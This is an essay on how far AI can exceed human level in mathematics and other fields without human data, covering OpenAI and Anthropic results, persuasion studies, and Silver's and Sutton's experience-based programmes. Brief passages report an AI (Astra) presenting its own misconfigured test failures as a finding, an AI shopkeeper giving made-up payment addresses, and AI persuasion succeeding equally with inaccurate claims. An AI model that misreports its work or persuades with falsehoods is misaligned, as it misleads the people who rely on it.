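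The third possibility is that the AI tried a very large number of ideas and used a reliable checker to pick out the ones that worked. In that case, we would expect high costs and untidy proofs. An OpenAI researcher estimated that the Navier–Stokes effort cost several million dollars in computing, and the first Riemann proof was more than 200 times longer than it needed to be. But OpenAI's agents found the Navier–Stokes proof before another model spent 17 hours translating it into Lean, so a formal check of finished proofs can't have guided most of the search. The agents must have been fairly good at judging unfinished ideas.

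If search explained most of the success, AI should also do unusually well at finding counterexamples, which are often easy to check. Yet djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. In the October release, the share was 21%.

All three factors probably contributed, though the published details don't show exactly how much each did. Any of them counts against the idea that a system that starts by imitating people must stay near the best human level. Silver and Sutton were right that human data doesn't contain new theorems, but models trained on it still reached some very deep ones through further training and search. The results don't show what imitation alone could have done. But if reinforcement learning only sharpened these models, their pretrained versions could already produce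 steps that no mathematician had found, though only rarely.

### The human share

People's contributions varied a lot from one result to another.

| Result | Who chose the problem | Who set the route | Who judged progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes, September | OpenAI staff | Agents, with staff passing ideas between groups | Agents and staff, then Lean |
| October release | OpenAI staff | Usually the model, from one prompt | Mostly undisclosed; complete Lean proofs for 42% |
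| Riemann hypothesis | Alpöge | Alpöge at first, then increasingly Claude | Alpöge and Claude, then Lean |

OpenAI's staff made important decisions in the work on Navier–Stokes, though they did not supply the key mathematical step. They had some groups of agents try to prove that flows stay smooth and others try to prove the opposite, so nobody had to guess in advance which was true. When a group of nearly 100 agents solved the related problem about fluids without viscosity, staff moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. Staff later used an AI tool to collect the most useful insights from each group and share them with the others.

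OpenAI's agents tried the Riemann hypothesis, one of the other Millennium problems, in September without success. This is only weak evidence that Alpöge's guidance was necessary, because those agents had little time and ran on a different model. Anthropic could learn more by giving the same version of Claude the hypothesis without Alpöge's simplified setting.

Expert guidance isn't always necessary. Dan Abramov, a programmer and self-described maths novice, asked Claude to pick an open problem about surreal numbers, a number system that includes infinitely large and infinitely small numbers. After a month of spare-time work, Abramov had a Lean proof of a 50-year-old conjecture by John Conway (Abramov, 2026, *How I Vibed a Proof of Conway’s Conjecture*). In August, Anthropic said that Claude, when asked to try the Riemann hypothesis, had instead found an improved bound on the zeta function's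 zeros. The bound rose from 41.6% to 67.2%, according to Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem*.

### Questions, theories and explanations

Mathematicians also pose questions, build theories and explain why things are true, and the evidence that AI surpasses them at these tasks is much weaker. Nearly all the famous results answered questions that people had asked. Even Claude's choice for Abramov was a conjecture that Conway had already stated. In *Claude-shaped science*, the physicist Matthew Schwartz (2026) describes something similar from using Claude to connect calculations in physics with ecology, genetics and other fields. He found that the connections were often correct but unremarkable until specialists steered the work towards questions that mattered in their fields.

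Theory-building is harder to judge. Sauer called the two October solutions "deeply creative". But Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the Navier–Stokes problem, said the heroes of that story were Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, who devised the strategy that AI completed. Buckmaster thinks Martínez-Zoroa deserves a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. Williams thinks the Riemann proof is too long and rough for anyone to say yet whether its ideas will help elsewhere. Mathematicians may need years to find out whether chains of theta lifts are useful for other problems.

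Explanation has been AI's clearest weakness. Buckmaster called the first AI-written proof that Alpöge sent during their collaboration "the most horrendous I have ever read". De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof must give people insight, so unreadable code doesn't count as one. This is partly a dispute about the word "proof". The theorems in hundreds of papers and books that assume the Riemann hypothesis now hold, whether or not anyone understands why it is true. But many mathematicians wanted the understanding more than the answer. Isabelle Gallagher, head of the French Mathematical Society, compares the use of AI to doping and argues that the profession had already begun to value productivity and reputation over the substance of its work (Gallagher 2026, in *Slow Maths*).

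AI may improve at explaining too. Claude helped shorten the Riemann proof within five days, and the team also released a longer edition, of about 300,000 lines, meant to be easier to read. Rubinstein wrote the unfinished guide with help from Claude, Codex and Gemini.

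## In which strategically important fields can AI learn past human level without human data?

Mathematics systems can keep improving beyond the people whose work they learned from because the proof checker Lean accepts any correct proof, including one that no mathematician understands. Much of the work in software and computer security can be checked almost as well. Most work in biology can't, because experiments are slow, and in war and politics nobody can run the same contest twice. Nearly all the systems in these fields started from a model pretrained on human text, so learning "without human data" means improving without new human demonstrations or ratings.

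### What does a field need?

AI can learn past human level without human data only in fields with a clear measure of success. A program either passes its tests or fails them, whereas historians still argue about whether particular wars were worth winning. The measure also has to stay valid beyond human level. Doctors' ratings of treatment plans, based on reading them, become less useful once the plans are better than anything the doctors would have thought of, but counting how many patients recover still works.

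A test with a maximum score is useful only until a model reaches it. OpenAI reports in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, and 100% on ExploitBench, a computer security test.

Trials also have to be fast and cheap. AlphaGo Zero could learn from millions of games only because each one was quick. The table shows how long a million trials take if a developer runs a thousand at a time. The 40-minute figure comes from OpenAI and is how long GPT-6 Astra needs for a typical task on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using ordinary computer programs.

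| Length of one trial | Time for a million trials |
|---|---|
| 1 second (a short program) | 17 minutes |
| 14 minutes (a persuasive conversation) | 10 days |
| 40 minutes (an office task on a computer) | 4 weeks |
| 1 week (a quick laboratory experiment) | 19 years |
| 10 months (a lasting change of opinion) | 830 years |

A system that has already learned a lot may need far fewer trials. One system learned to predict the results of AI experiments much better than a majority vote of specialists from only 6,000 comparisons. If each comparison took a week and a thousand ran at a time, all 6,000 would take six weeks.

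A simulator can replace real trials that are too slow, but only if it is accurate. Suppose a simulator estimates the power of 1,000 equally powerful engine designs, with a random error that has a standard deviation of 5%. On average, the design that looks best will seem about 16% more powerful than it is, or about 24% with a million designs. Searching more designs therefore makes a flawed simulator more misleading. Go doesn't have this problem, because a computer can simulate the game exactly.

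The next table applies these tests to six fields that matter for economic or military power.

| Field | What gives the reward | Time per trial | What people still supply | Has AI passed the best people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software and AI research | Software tests, running speed, results of training runs | Seconds to weeks | Priorities, and judgement about which results to pursue | On some narrow problems |
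| Computer security and cryptography | An attack that works | Seconds to days | Targets and limits | Probably, in finding some weaknesses |
| Chip design | Simulated speed, power use and size | Minutes to days, but months for a real chip | The specification and the simulator | On parts of some circuits |
| Biology and materials | Laboratory measurements | Days to years | Most of the experiments | On a few prediction tasks |
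| Persuasion | Changes in opinions or donations | Minutes, but months for lasting effects | The listeners | Yes, in text conversations with strangers |
| Military and political strategy | Victory, if people can agree on what counts as one | Months to decades | Goals, and the assumptions in any simulation | No good evidence |

### Software and AI research

A computer can run most programs in seconds, test whether they work and time them, though the tests can let some mistakes through.

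AI research is less convenient for this kind of learning because the final test of an idea is a full-size training run, which takes weeks and costs a great deal. Researchers can first try the idea on a small model within hours, so small experiments serve as a simulator of large ones, but they aren't always accurate. For example, Claude agents used small models to look for ways for a model to learn from a weaker teacher, and one of the best methods they found made no clear difference on Claude Sonnet 4.

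Two OpenAI reports give the most detailed figures on how much of this work AI now does. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. The next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. By mid-August, agents were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday. Over the previous six months, however, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention.

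OpenAI published a second report under the same title in November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives its estimates of how often agents finished a task with no human help:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they give agents, so the rise in the success rate doesn't measure ability alone. Researchers who have learned what agents do well will give them more of that work, which raises the rate, but researchers who trust agents more may also give them harder tasks, which would lower it.

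The success rate also varied with the kind of work. From August to mid-October it was 79% for watching training runs for problems but only 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. The 25% rate is surprising, because a computer can measure whether such code works and how fast it is. This gives AI a clear reward to learn from, but evidently such a reward doesn't make every task easy to learn.

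Use of coding agents is growing quickly anyway. The median OpenAI researcher used just over $600 of AI a day at list prices in mid-August and $2,400 in October. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* describes the recent trend. In response to a hypothetical survey question, the median researcher said they would have given up 30% of their team's computing power to keep the best coding agents.

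None of this shows AI doing research better than the best researchers. The success rates are for tasks that people assigned and could mostly have done themselves, and OpenAI notes that people still set priorities and decide which ideas and results to pursue. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. A system could learn some of that planning from results, but each large training run it learns from takes weeks and a lot of computing power.

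### Computer security and cryptography

Computer security meets all four requirements unusually well, at least for attackers. An attack clearly succeeds or fails, and a system can practise on a private copy of the real software, so there's no gap between simulation and reality. Defence is harder to reward, because even a thousand failed attacks don't prove that a program has no weaknesses.

OpenAI's restrictions on its own model, Astra, are some evidence of how far this has gone. In August, OpenAI moved work on Astra into more secure research environments after preliminary evidence suggested that the model might have "critical" cyber capabilities under the company's safety framework. This was a precaution and does not show that Astra was better than the best human hackers.

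The cryptographic results of December 2026 allow a more direct comparison between AI and the best people. Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at each company, working independently, had discovered flaws in cryptographic methods now used on the internet while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the mathematics itself, so they have been there from the start. The two companies say the flaws pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the new US standards designed to resist quantum computers.

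Cryptographers trust a system only after many experts have tried to break it and failed, so a new weakness in widely used cryptography is one that many very able people missed. Intelligence agencies may have known about it without telling anyone. The companies are also withholding their methods, and it's unclear from the statement how much of the work the models did and how much the researchers did. But two separate teams succeeded within months of each other, both while testing new models, so the models were probably essential.

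### Chip design

Engineers simulate a chip thoroughly before manufacturing it, because a mistake in the finished product takes months and a lot of money to fix. An AI system can therefore try many layouts and circuits in simulation and get fairly reliable estimates of their speed, power use and size. People still have to decide what the chip is for, since a phone needs a chip that saves power, while a data centre might accept more heat for more speed.

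There is little evidence that AI designs better chips than the best engineers. AlphaEvolve improved parts of existing circuits, which is a much smaller achievement than designing a whole chip. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) includes chip design in a benchmark of 206 tasks across 11 fields, an average of about 19 per field. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall, despite being weak at software engineering. A ranking of models can't show whether any of them would beat a good chip designer.

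### Biology and materials

Laboratory measurements are an excellent reward for training AI because a cell's response to a drug doesn't depend on what any expert expected. But it is hard to get enough of them. Robots can run more experiments in parallel, but they can't make cells divide faster or shorten a trial that has to follow patients for five years.

Suppose a project takes a year, with four months spent on ideas and analysis and eight on experiments. If AI made the ideas and analysis instantaneous, the project would still take eight months, making it only 1.5 times as fast. Likewise, OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the main bottlenecks in its own research. Better ideas would help more than faster ones, since a researcher who needs half as many experiments saves months in the laboratory.

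OpenAI's *Science at the Frontier*, a report on more than 1,800 scientists who use ChatGPT, found that 68% had used it to develop research ideas and that 98% of those surveyed expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. These figures describe use and expectations among people who had already chosen ChatGPT, so they don't show how good the ideas were.

Accurate simulators would remove much of the delay, and a few exist for narrow questions. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is far more accurate than an unaided expert. It was trained to match laboratory measurements rather than human judgement, but people had to collect those measurements first, over about half a century. Most questions in biology have no comparable record. When the latest AI agents ranked laboratory experiments by their likely results, their rankings agreed only moderately with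 the measured results, so they can't yet replace the laboratory as a source of rewards.

### Persuasion

An AI learning to persuade is rewarded for changing what people believe or do. This reward stays valid at any level of skill, because a technique can persuade people who don't understand it, but it does require real people.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI with several groups of human persuaders in nearly 19,000 text conversations. In the main experiments, people rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it with a person or an AI, and then rated it again. AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than 56 elite debaters did, four of whom were world champions. The debaters had chosen the issues and spent an average of eight paid hours on research. AI also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. None of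 the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments was clearly more persuasive than the AI.

The last experiment used real money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that used to raise money for the charity. Compared with a conversation about something unrelated, the AI raised the average donation by 21p and the canvassers by 7p.

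The AI's advantage seems to have come from the amount of information it provided. Its replies averaged 294 words and began in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it lost its entire lead over the debaters, who had by then spent about eight hours studying the AI that beat them. The advantage still matters because a real campaign has no reason to slow its AI down, but it is more an advantage in speed and volume than in understanding people.

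The researchers instructed these general-purpose models to give people plenty of facts, but didn't train them on the outcomes of the conversations. Reinforcement learning on those outcomes might produce much stronger persuaders. A company with millions of users could run the necessary trials, since it could hold a million 14-minute conversations in a day.

The reward would have two serious flaws, however. First, it would favour quick changes of opinion that later reverse. In a follow-up survey five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Rewarding only lasting changes would mean waiting months for each result. Second, it wouldn't reward honesty. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and listeners mostly couldn't tell them apart.

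Hackenburg and colleagues also note that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better than the people they tested. The listeners in their study were paid volunteers talking to strangers. Persuading a wary head of government over several years is a very different task, and nobody has data from a large number of attempts at it.

### War, politics and business

Anyone learning political or military strategy purely from results has few results to learn from. The United States has held 60 presidential elections. By the usual statistical standards, it would take nearly 800 to distinguish a campaign strategy that wins 55% of the time from one that wins 50%, even if the elections were all alike. Wars vary even more than elections, and opponents prepare for whatever worked last time.

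War games can supply millions of trials, but people have to write the rules, which include guesses about when soldiers will stop fighting and when a government will give in. A program may become superhuman at the game by exploiting a wrong guess and then fail in a real war. Programs have reached the top ranks of players in StarCraft and Diplomacy, where the rules are exact and a game can be over in minutes or hours. Neither result shows that a program could do the same in a conflict whose rules nobody knows.

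The counterargument is that strategy contains many smaller problems with good reward signals. A system can learn to intercept missiles in a physics simulator. An army can measure delays in its supply network, and a political campaign can compare thousands of advertisements. An army or party that did such tasks better than its rivals might win without superhuman grand strategy.

Developers can also get feedback faster by using past events instead of waiting for new ones. A developer could train a model on documents up to 1990, ask it what happened next, and score thousands of its forecasts immediately. This would teach it to predict, which is a large part of strategy. But the historical record contains only the results of decisions that people made. A developer can use it to reward a model for predicting that the Cuban missile crisis would end peacefully, but it can't show what would have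 happened if the United States had bombed Cuba.

A model trained to assess plans could evaluate decisions that nobody made. But it would probably share experts' blind spots if it learned from their assessments, and there would again be too few real outcomes if it learned from those instead.

Business falls somewhere in between. There are many firms, and most can count their sales every day. Toner's *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* describes an experiment in which an AI ran a small shop for Anthropic's employees. It sold metal cubes at a loss because it hadn't looked up what they cost, and it sometimes gave customers a made-up payment address. A system could learn to avoid mistakes like these from a few weeks of accounts. It is much harder to learn from results whether to spend ten years developing a new product.

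### Does skill at checkable tasks carry over?

If the reasoning a model learned from mathematics and programming also worked in military strategy, the model wouldn't need thousands of wars to learn from. Some transfer clearly happens. In *Absolute Zero*, practising on short programs improved models' mathematics. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests how well a system explores and solves unfamiliar environments. OpenAI quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation as saying that the model used actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of the levels. The persuasion results may be another example of transfer, since those experiments used general-purpose models.

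These examples are weaker evidence than they look. Mathematics and ARC-AGI-3 both have exact scores, so they show only that skill transfers between checkable tasks. Persuasion is a better example because it has no automatic checker, but the models had also read a great deal of human argument and had probably been trained on human ratings, and either could have produced their skill.

Ordinary professional work is a more useful test because much of it can't be checked automatically. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks from their workplace, Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI. The tasks included planning research projects and designing graphics, and the team graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the requirements on average. The models did better on clearly defined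 tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones that needed judgement.

In a pilot experiment, Astra set the limit on answer length too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. Astra then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. The code ran, but noticing that the result made no sense required judgement, which the code couldn't check.

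Newer models haven't closed the gap. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models did everyday work well enough to meet Epoch's standard for employees, not even the two that scored highest on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

A model's lead in one checkable field may not extend to another. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 on Epoch's mathematics index but 164 on Epoch's software index, behind Fable 5.1's 167. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) call this kind of unevenness jaggedness in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, noting that models can match experts on hard tasks while failing others that most people find simple.

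Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, considers Fable 5.2 "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer, and says its remaining gaps are no longer mainly simple errors. That is a high standard, but it leaves out the physical world and dealing with other people, both of which matter a great deal in war and politics. The comparison is also with most experts, not the best ones.

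Researchers can't tell from finished models how much skill carries over from checkable tasks to strategy, because developers combine reinforcement learning on those tasks with demonstrations, human ratings and better pretraining. A developer could isolate the effect by training one base model further with reinforcement learning on only mathematics and code, saving copies along the way. Each copy could then forecast hundreds of future political and military events. If the forecasts improved with training and eventually beat those of the best human forecasters, that would be good evidence that at least the predictive part of strategy can be learned from unrelated problems.

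## Does inherited human culture hold AI back or carry it forward?

The leading AI companies first train a model on much of what people have written, then improve it with reinforcement learning. Two new companies, Ineffable Intelligence and Oak Lab, are pursuing systems that learn from their own experience. So far the evidence favours starting from human culture, mainly because it makes the search for good ideas feasible. But this inheritance also makes a model less likely to produce some ideas.

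### The superlearner and Oak Lab

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, left Google DeepMind to run Ineffable Intelligence in London. The company raised $1.1 billion at a $5 billion valuation in April 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*). It still had no product in June, according to Stanciuc (2026, *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*).

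Silver plans to build what he calls a superlearner. *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, by Huang and Lin of Sequoia Capital, which has invested in the company, describes the approach as "No pre-training. No imitation." The superlearner would discover everything, from basic movements to scientific theories, by acting and observing the results. Huang and Lin think it could rediscover language, science and mathematics and then go beyond them. This plan goes further than *Welcome to the Era of Experience* called for, because Silver could have added experience to a model already trained on human text. AlphaGo Zero is his best precedent for training without human data.

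Richard Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed, who announced Oak Lab in July 2026, object more to what happens after training than to the use of human text. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Javed says "We can do as much pre-training as we want", but he objects to developers then freezing the network. A chatbot can use new information in its prompt, but the conversation doesn't change its weights, which store the concepts it has learned.

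Sutton sometimes goes further, as in a talk that July where, according to the Chinese science news site ScienceNet (2026), he argued that a true superintelligence must free itself from human preconceptions. On the podcast, though, he says that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends", and have conflicted only because researchers who were fond of human knowledge neglected learning. He also expects future robots to start as copies of experienced robots, so they too would inherit knowledge, but from other robots rather than from people.

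### The big world hypothesis

Sutton and Javed base their case on their "big world hypothesis" that the world is far more complex than any agent in it. One reason is that the world contains other agents, and two equally large minds can't hold complete models of each other, let alone of everything else. An agent therefore has to rely on rough approximations, and the best approximation depends on where the agent is. A delivery robot in a hilly, icy town needs to know more about slipping than one in Singapore. Training beforehand can't cover every such case in detail, so the agent has to keep learning.

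This is also why Sutton calls synthetic data "a big mistake". A program that generates training data captures far less than the real world contains. It leaves out details such as the wear in a particular robot's motors or what an investor is thinking. Javed adds that somebody has to decide which synthetic data are worth having. An expert would have to work out how a drone can navigate by echolocation before generating data to train it, whereas the drone could learn from its own flights.

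The interviewer pointed out that several self-driving car companies train mostly in simulation. Javed replied that teams of engineers had to compare the simulator with real roads and keep fixing it. He wants agents to learn their own simulators and correct them when a prediction fails.

This argument is strong for robots and people but weak for mathematics, where systems already write their own practice problems and Lean checks the answers exactly. Sutton accepts that mathematics and Go are special because their rules are known. The argument may also count against Silver's plan. Huang and Lin say the superlearner will learn "in a world built to teach it", and if that world is a simulation, it will be too small in the way Sutton describes.

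### How OaK is meant to work

Oak Lab's design is called OaK, for Options and Knowledge. An option is a way of behaving plus a rule for when to stop, such as "walk until you reach the door". According to The Decoder, the design calls for an agent that starts with no knowledge of any particular world, learns only by observing, acting and receiving rewards, and treats every goal as making a single number as large as possible.

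The agent builds its own concepts, without anyone supplying them, in five steps. Suppose a household robot detects that a kettle is sometimes hot. It constructs a feature, "the kettle is hot", and sets itself the task of making that feature true. It learns an option that does so, then learns a model of what the option leads to (hot water, after about three minutes). Finally, it plans with that model, so it can treat heating the kettle as one step in making tea, without considering every movement of its arm.

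All this requires a network that can keep learning without overwriting what it knows, a failure called catastrophic forgetting. According to Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025), every weight gets its own step size, which the system also learns:

$$w_i \leftarrow w_i - \eta_i\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i}$$

Here $L$ is the error and $\eta_i$ controls how far weight $w_i$ moves after each example. Most standard training sets one overall rate. In OaK, a weight that holds settled knowledge would have a tiny $\eta_i$, and a weight that tracks something new would have a larger $\eta_i$. Sutton's group has also published continual backprop, a method that keeps adding units with random weights to maintain variety in the network.

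OaK is still a plan. Sutton said in July that it couldn't be built yet, and that human-level AI might take 5, 10 or even 20 years. DeepMind's MuZero learned a model of its world and planned with it in Go, chess and Atari games, so Sutton overstates when he says on the podcast that no system has done this. Javed's narrower claim, that no system plans this way with abstractions it discovered for itself, is easier to defend.

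### What blind search costs

One argument for building on human culture is that it makes the search for solutions more efficient. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), points out that giving more computing power to brute-force search fails in virtually every realistic field, even chess. The breakthroughs came from searching more efficiently, with better starting assumptions and shortcuts, and human text contains an enormous supply of both.

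Suppose a proof takes 40 steps. Each step has 20 options, and only one of them works. The checker accepts only a complete proof. People choose the right option 80% of the time, except at one step in the last column, where they choose it once in a million times.

| How the system chooses | Average attempts, all steps familiar | Average attempts, one unfamiliar step |
|---|---|---|
| At random | $10^{52}$ | $10^{52}$ |
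| As people do | 7,500 | 6 billion |
| As people do nine times in ten, otherwise at random | 390,000 | 56 million |

Inherited human culture can hold an AI system back, since a human blind spot makes the proof 800,000 times harder to find. But the system still does far better than one that starts with no knowledge, and a little random exploration removes most of the added difficulty. People would need a blind spot this severe at nine of the 40 steps before random guessing became the better method, and by then both methods would have almost no chance of finding the proof.

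Learning from scratch worked in Go because every game has a winner, even if both players move at random, so a program gets useful feedback from the start. Drug design lacks this feedback because molecules chosen at random almost never work as drugs. In StarCraft II, the version of AlphaStar trained without human data learned almost nothing in the time it had.

Text supplies goals as well as methods. People had already stated nearly all the famous problems that AI solved in 2026. A superlearner that had read nothing might become very good at answering questions nobody cares about. If it invented its own language, it would have to learn ours before it could tell anyone what it had found. The self-taught Diplomacy program DORA had a similar problem, because it had learned conventions its human partners didn't share.

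### How human groups improve on what they copy

Copying doesn't sound like a way to make progress, but people have made most of theirs by copying. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich offered an explanation in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004). In his model, $N$ learners all try to copy the most skilled person in the group. The typical copy falls short of the original by an amount $\alpha$. The copies also vary, by an amount $\beta$, so a lucky learner sometimes ends up better than the teacher, and the next generation copies that learner. The group's average skill changes in each generation by

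$$-\alpha + \beta\,(0.577 + \ln N)$$

If $\alpha$ is five times $\beta$, a group needs about 83 learners to avoid losing the skill. For a skill that is harder to copy, where $\alpha$ is eight times $\beta$, the group needs about 1,700. Henrich used the model to explain why Tasmanians seem to have stopped making bone tools and some other equipment after rising seas cut them off from the Australian mainland.

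Dwight Read, one of his critics, argued that the Tasmanians' tools suited the way they lived. Vaesen, Collard and colleagues, in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016), also questioned his assumption that people usually learn from the best person available, since in many small societies children learn crafts mainly from their parents. The dispute is mostly about how much population size mattered in prehistory, but imperfect copying plus selection produces improvement as long as learners can tell who is doing well.

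In *Innovation in the collective brain* (2016), Michael Muthukrishna and Henrich argue that new ideas come from lucky errors, from recombining different people's ideas, and from deliberate small improvements. On this account, invention depends more on the network of people exchanging ideas than on any lone genius.

### Which of these steps can AI perform?

AI systems can now, to some extent, produce variations, select the successful ones, build on earlier work and share results. Sampling at a temperature above zero produces variation. A verifier picks out the successes, often more reliably than a human apprentice picks a teacher. AlphaEvolve makes small improvements to programs from earlier rounds. When OpenAI's agents worked on the Navier–Stokes problem, one group's solution to a related problem helped the others, though staff decided to pass it on.

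Software can also copy a file or a network exactly, an advantage no human society has had. This makes $\alpha$ zero in Henrich's formula, so even a single learner makes progress on average, and nothing is lost when an expert dies without a good apprentice. *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* (Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika, 2026) takes cultural evolution as a precedent for AI and suggests that human-level AI may arrive as a society of agents that can do more together than any one model.

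The weak point is $\beta$, the variation among attempts, because ten thousand copies of one model may all try much the same thing. In the formula, 100 agents whose attempts vary twice as much make more progress than 10,000 ordinary ones. The formula is only a rough guide to AI agents, but it shows why adding more of them may help less than making them differ from one another. Genewein and colleagues say that human organisations benefit from dividing up work and from the diversity of specialists. They leave open how far a group of identical language models can gain the benefit of diversity by starting from different prompts.

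### Do models all think alike?

There is good evidence that language models give less varied answers than people might expect. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. The answers formed two main clusters, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". The models came from different companies, so asking a second model may not produce a new idea. The AI agents that ranked laboratory experiments in 2026 agreed more with one another than with the measured results.

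This doesn't show that human culture is the cause. The training text must contain thousands of human metaphors about time that the models didn't use. Some of the narrowing happens later, when models are trained on human ratings. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that raters tend to prefer familiar-sounding text, so this training favours the most typical answer. When the researchers asked models for several answers with a probability for each, diversity in creative writing rose by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1, which means the models had inherited more variety than they normally displayed.

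Variety also helps little unless the unusual ideas work. In a study by Si, Yang and Hashimoto, experts rated a language model's research ideas as more novel than those of human researchers. The same team then had 43 researchers carry out ideas from both sources for *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), spending over 100 hours on each. After seeing the results, reviewers marked down the model's ideas much more than the human ones. An idea can seem new and still fail for reasons an experienced researcher would have foreseen.

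Comparisons of training with and without human examples would be better evidence, but outside games most of them remove only some of the human data. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning to a base model without first showing it worked examples of reasoning, because the team suspected that human patterns of reasoning might limit what the model would try. R1-Zero's accuracy on a competition mathematics test rose from about 16% to over 70%, but its output mixed languages and was hard to read. DeepSeek's finished model, R1, which did start from some examples, was easier to read and scored slightly higher, at about 80%. So human demonstrations were mostly unnecessary for the mathematics, and there is no sign that they did harm. But R1-Zero's base model had learned from a huge amount of human text, and the experiment didn't test the effect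 of removing that text.

Silver has better evidence that people's *methods* can hold AI back. In *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2025), Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, including Silver, let a system discover its own rule for reinforcement learning. Agents using that rule did better on a standard set of Atari games than agents using rules designed by researchers. But the test was still on games, and people designed the networks and the search that found the rule.

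### Several routes at once

The two programmes can be compatible. *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026), an essay for the DeepMind Institute, describes four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence: larger models and more data, new technical paradigms, better coordination among agents, and AI that improves AI. The longer Google DeepMind report, which defines superintelligence roughly as a system more capable than large organisations of people, says the routes can run in parallel and that progress on one may speed up the others.

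Ineffable and Oak Lab mostly follow the second route, since Genewein and colleagues mention pretraining by reinforcement learning as a possible paradigm shift. The large companies are also moving toward reinforcement learning, while still training on text. Genewein and colleagues expect high-quality text to run out later this decade. They also note that the training after pretraining, much of it reinforcement learning, has begun to use as much computation as pretraining, or more. The routes could also meet if a model trained on human text designed a successful superlearner. The superlearner would contain no human data, but human culture would still have made it possible.

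### What would count against each side?

Suppose a superlearner worked out much of known chemistry from experiments alone, using no more computation than a text-trained model needs to reach the same skill. That would refute the claim that blind search is impractical. If it then found a reaction that text-trained models with the same laboratory had missed in many thousands of attempts, that would be direct evidence that those models had inherited a blind spot from people. Failure would be harder to interpret, because the superlearner might only have needed more time or a better way to explore.

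The strongest evidence against the experience programme would be a text-trained model founding a successful new theory with concepts nobody had supplied. Javed says the ability to form new abstractions and plan with them is "totally missing" from current systems. Oak Lab's other main claim, about the importance of continual learning, is easier to test. A company could give two copies of the same model the same work for a year, updating the weights of the first and letting the second only keep notes. If the second copy then did just as well on unfamiliar problems, continual learning would matter much less than Sutton thinks.
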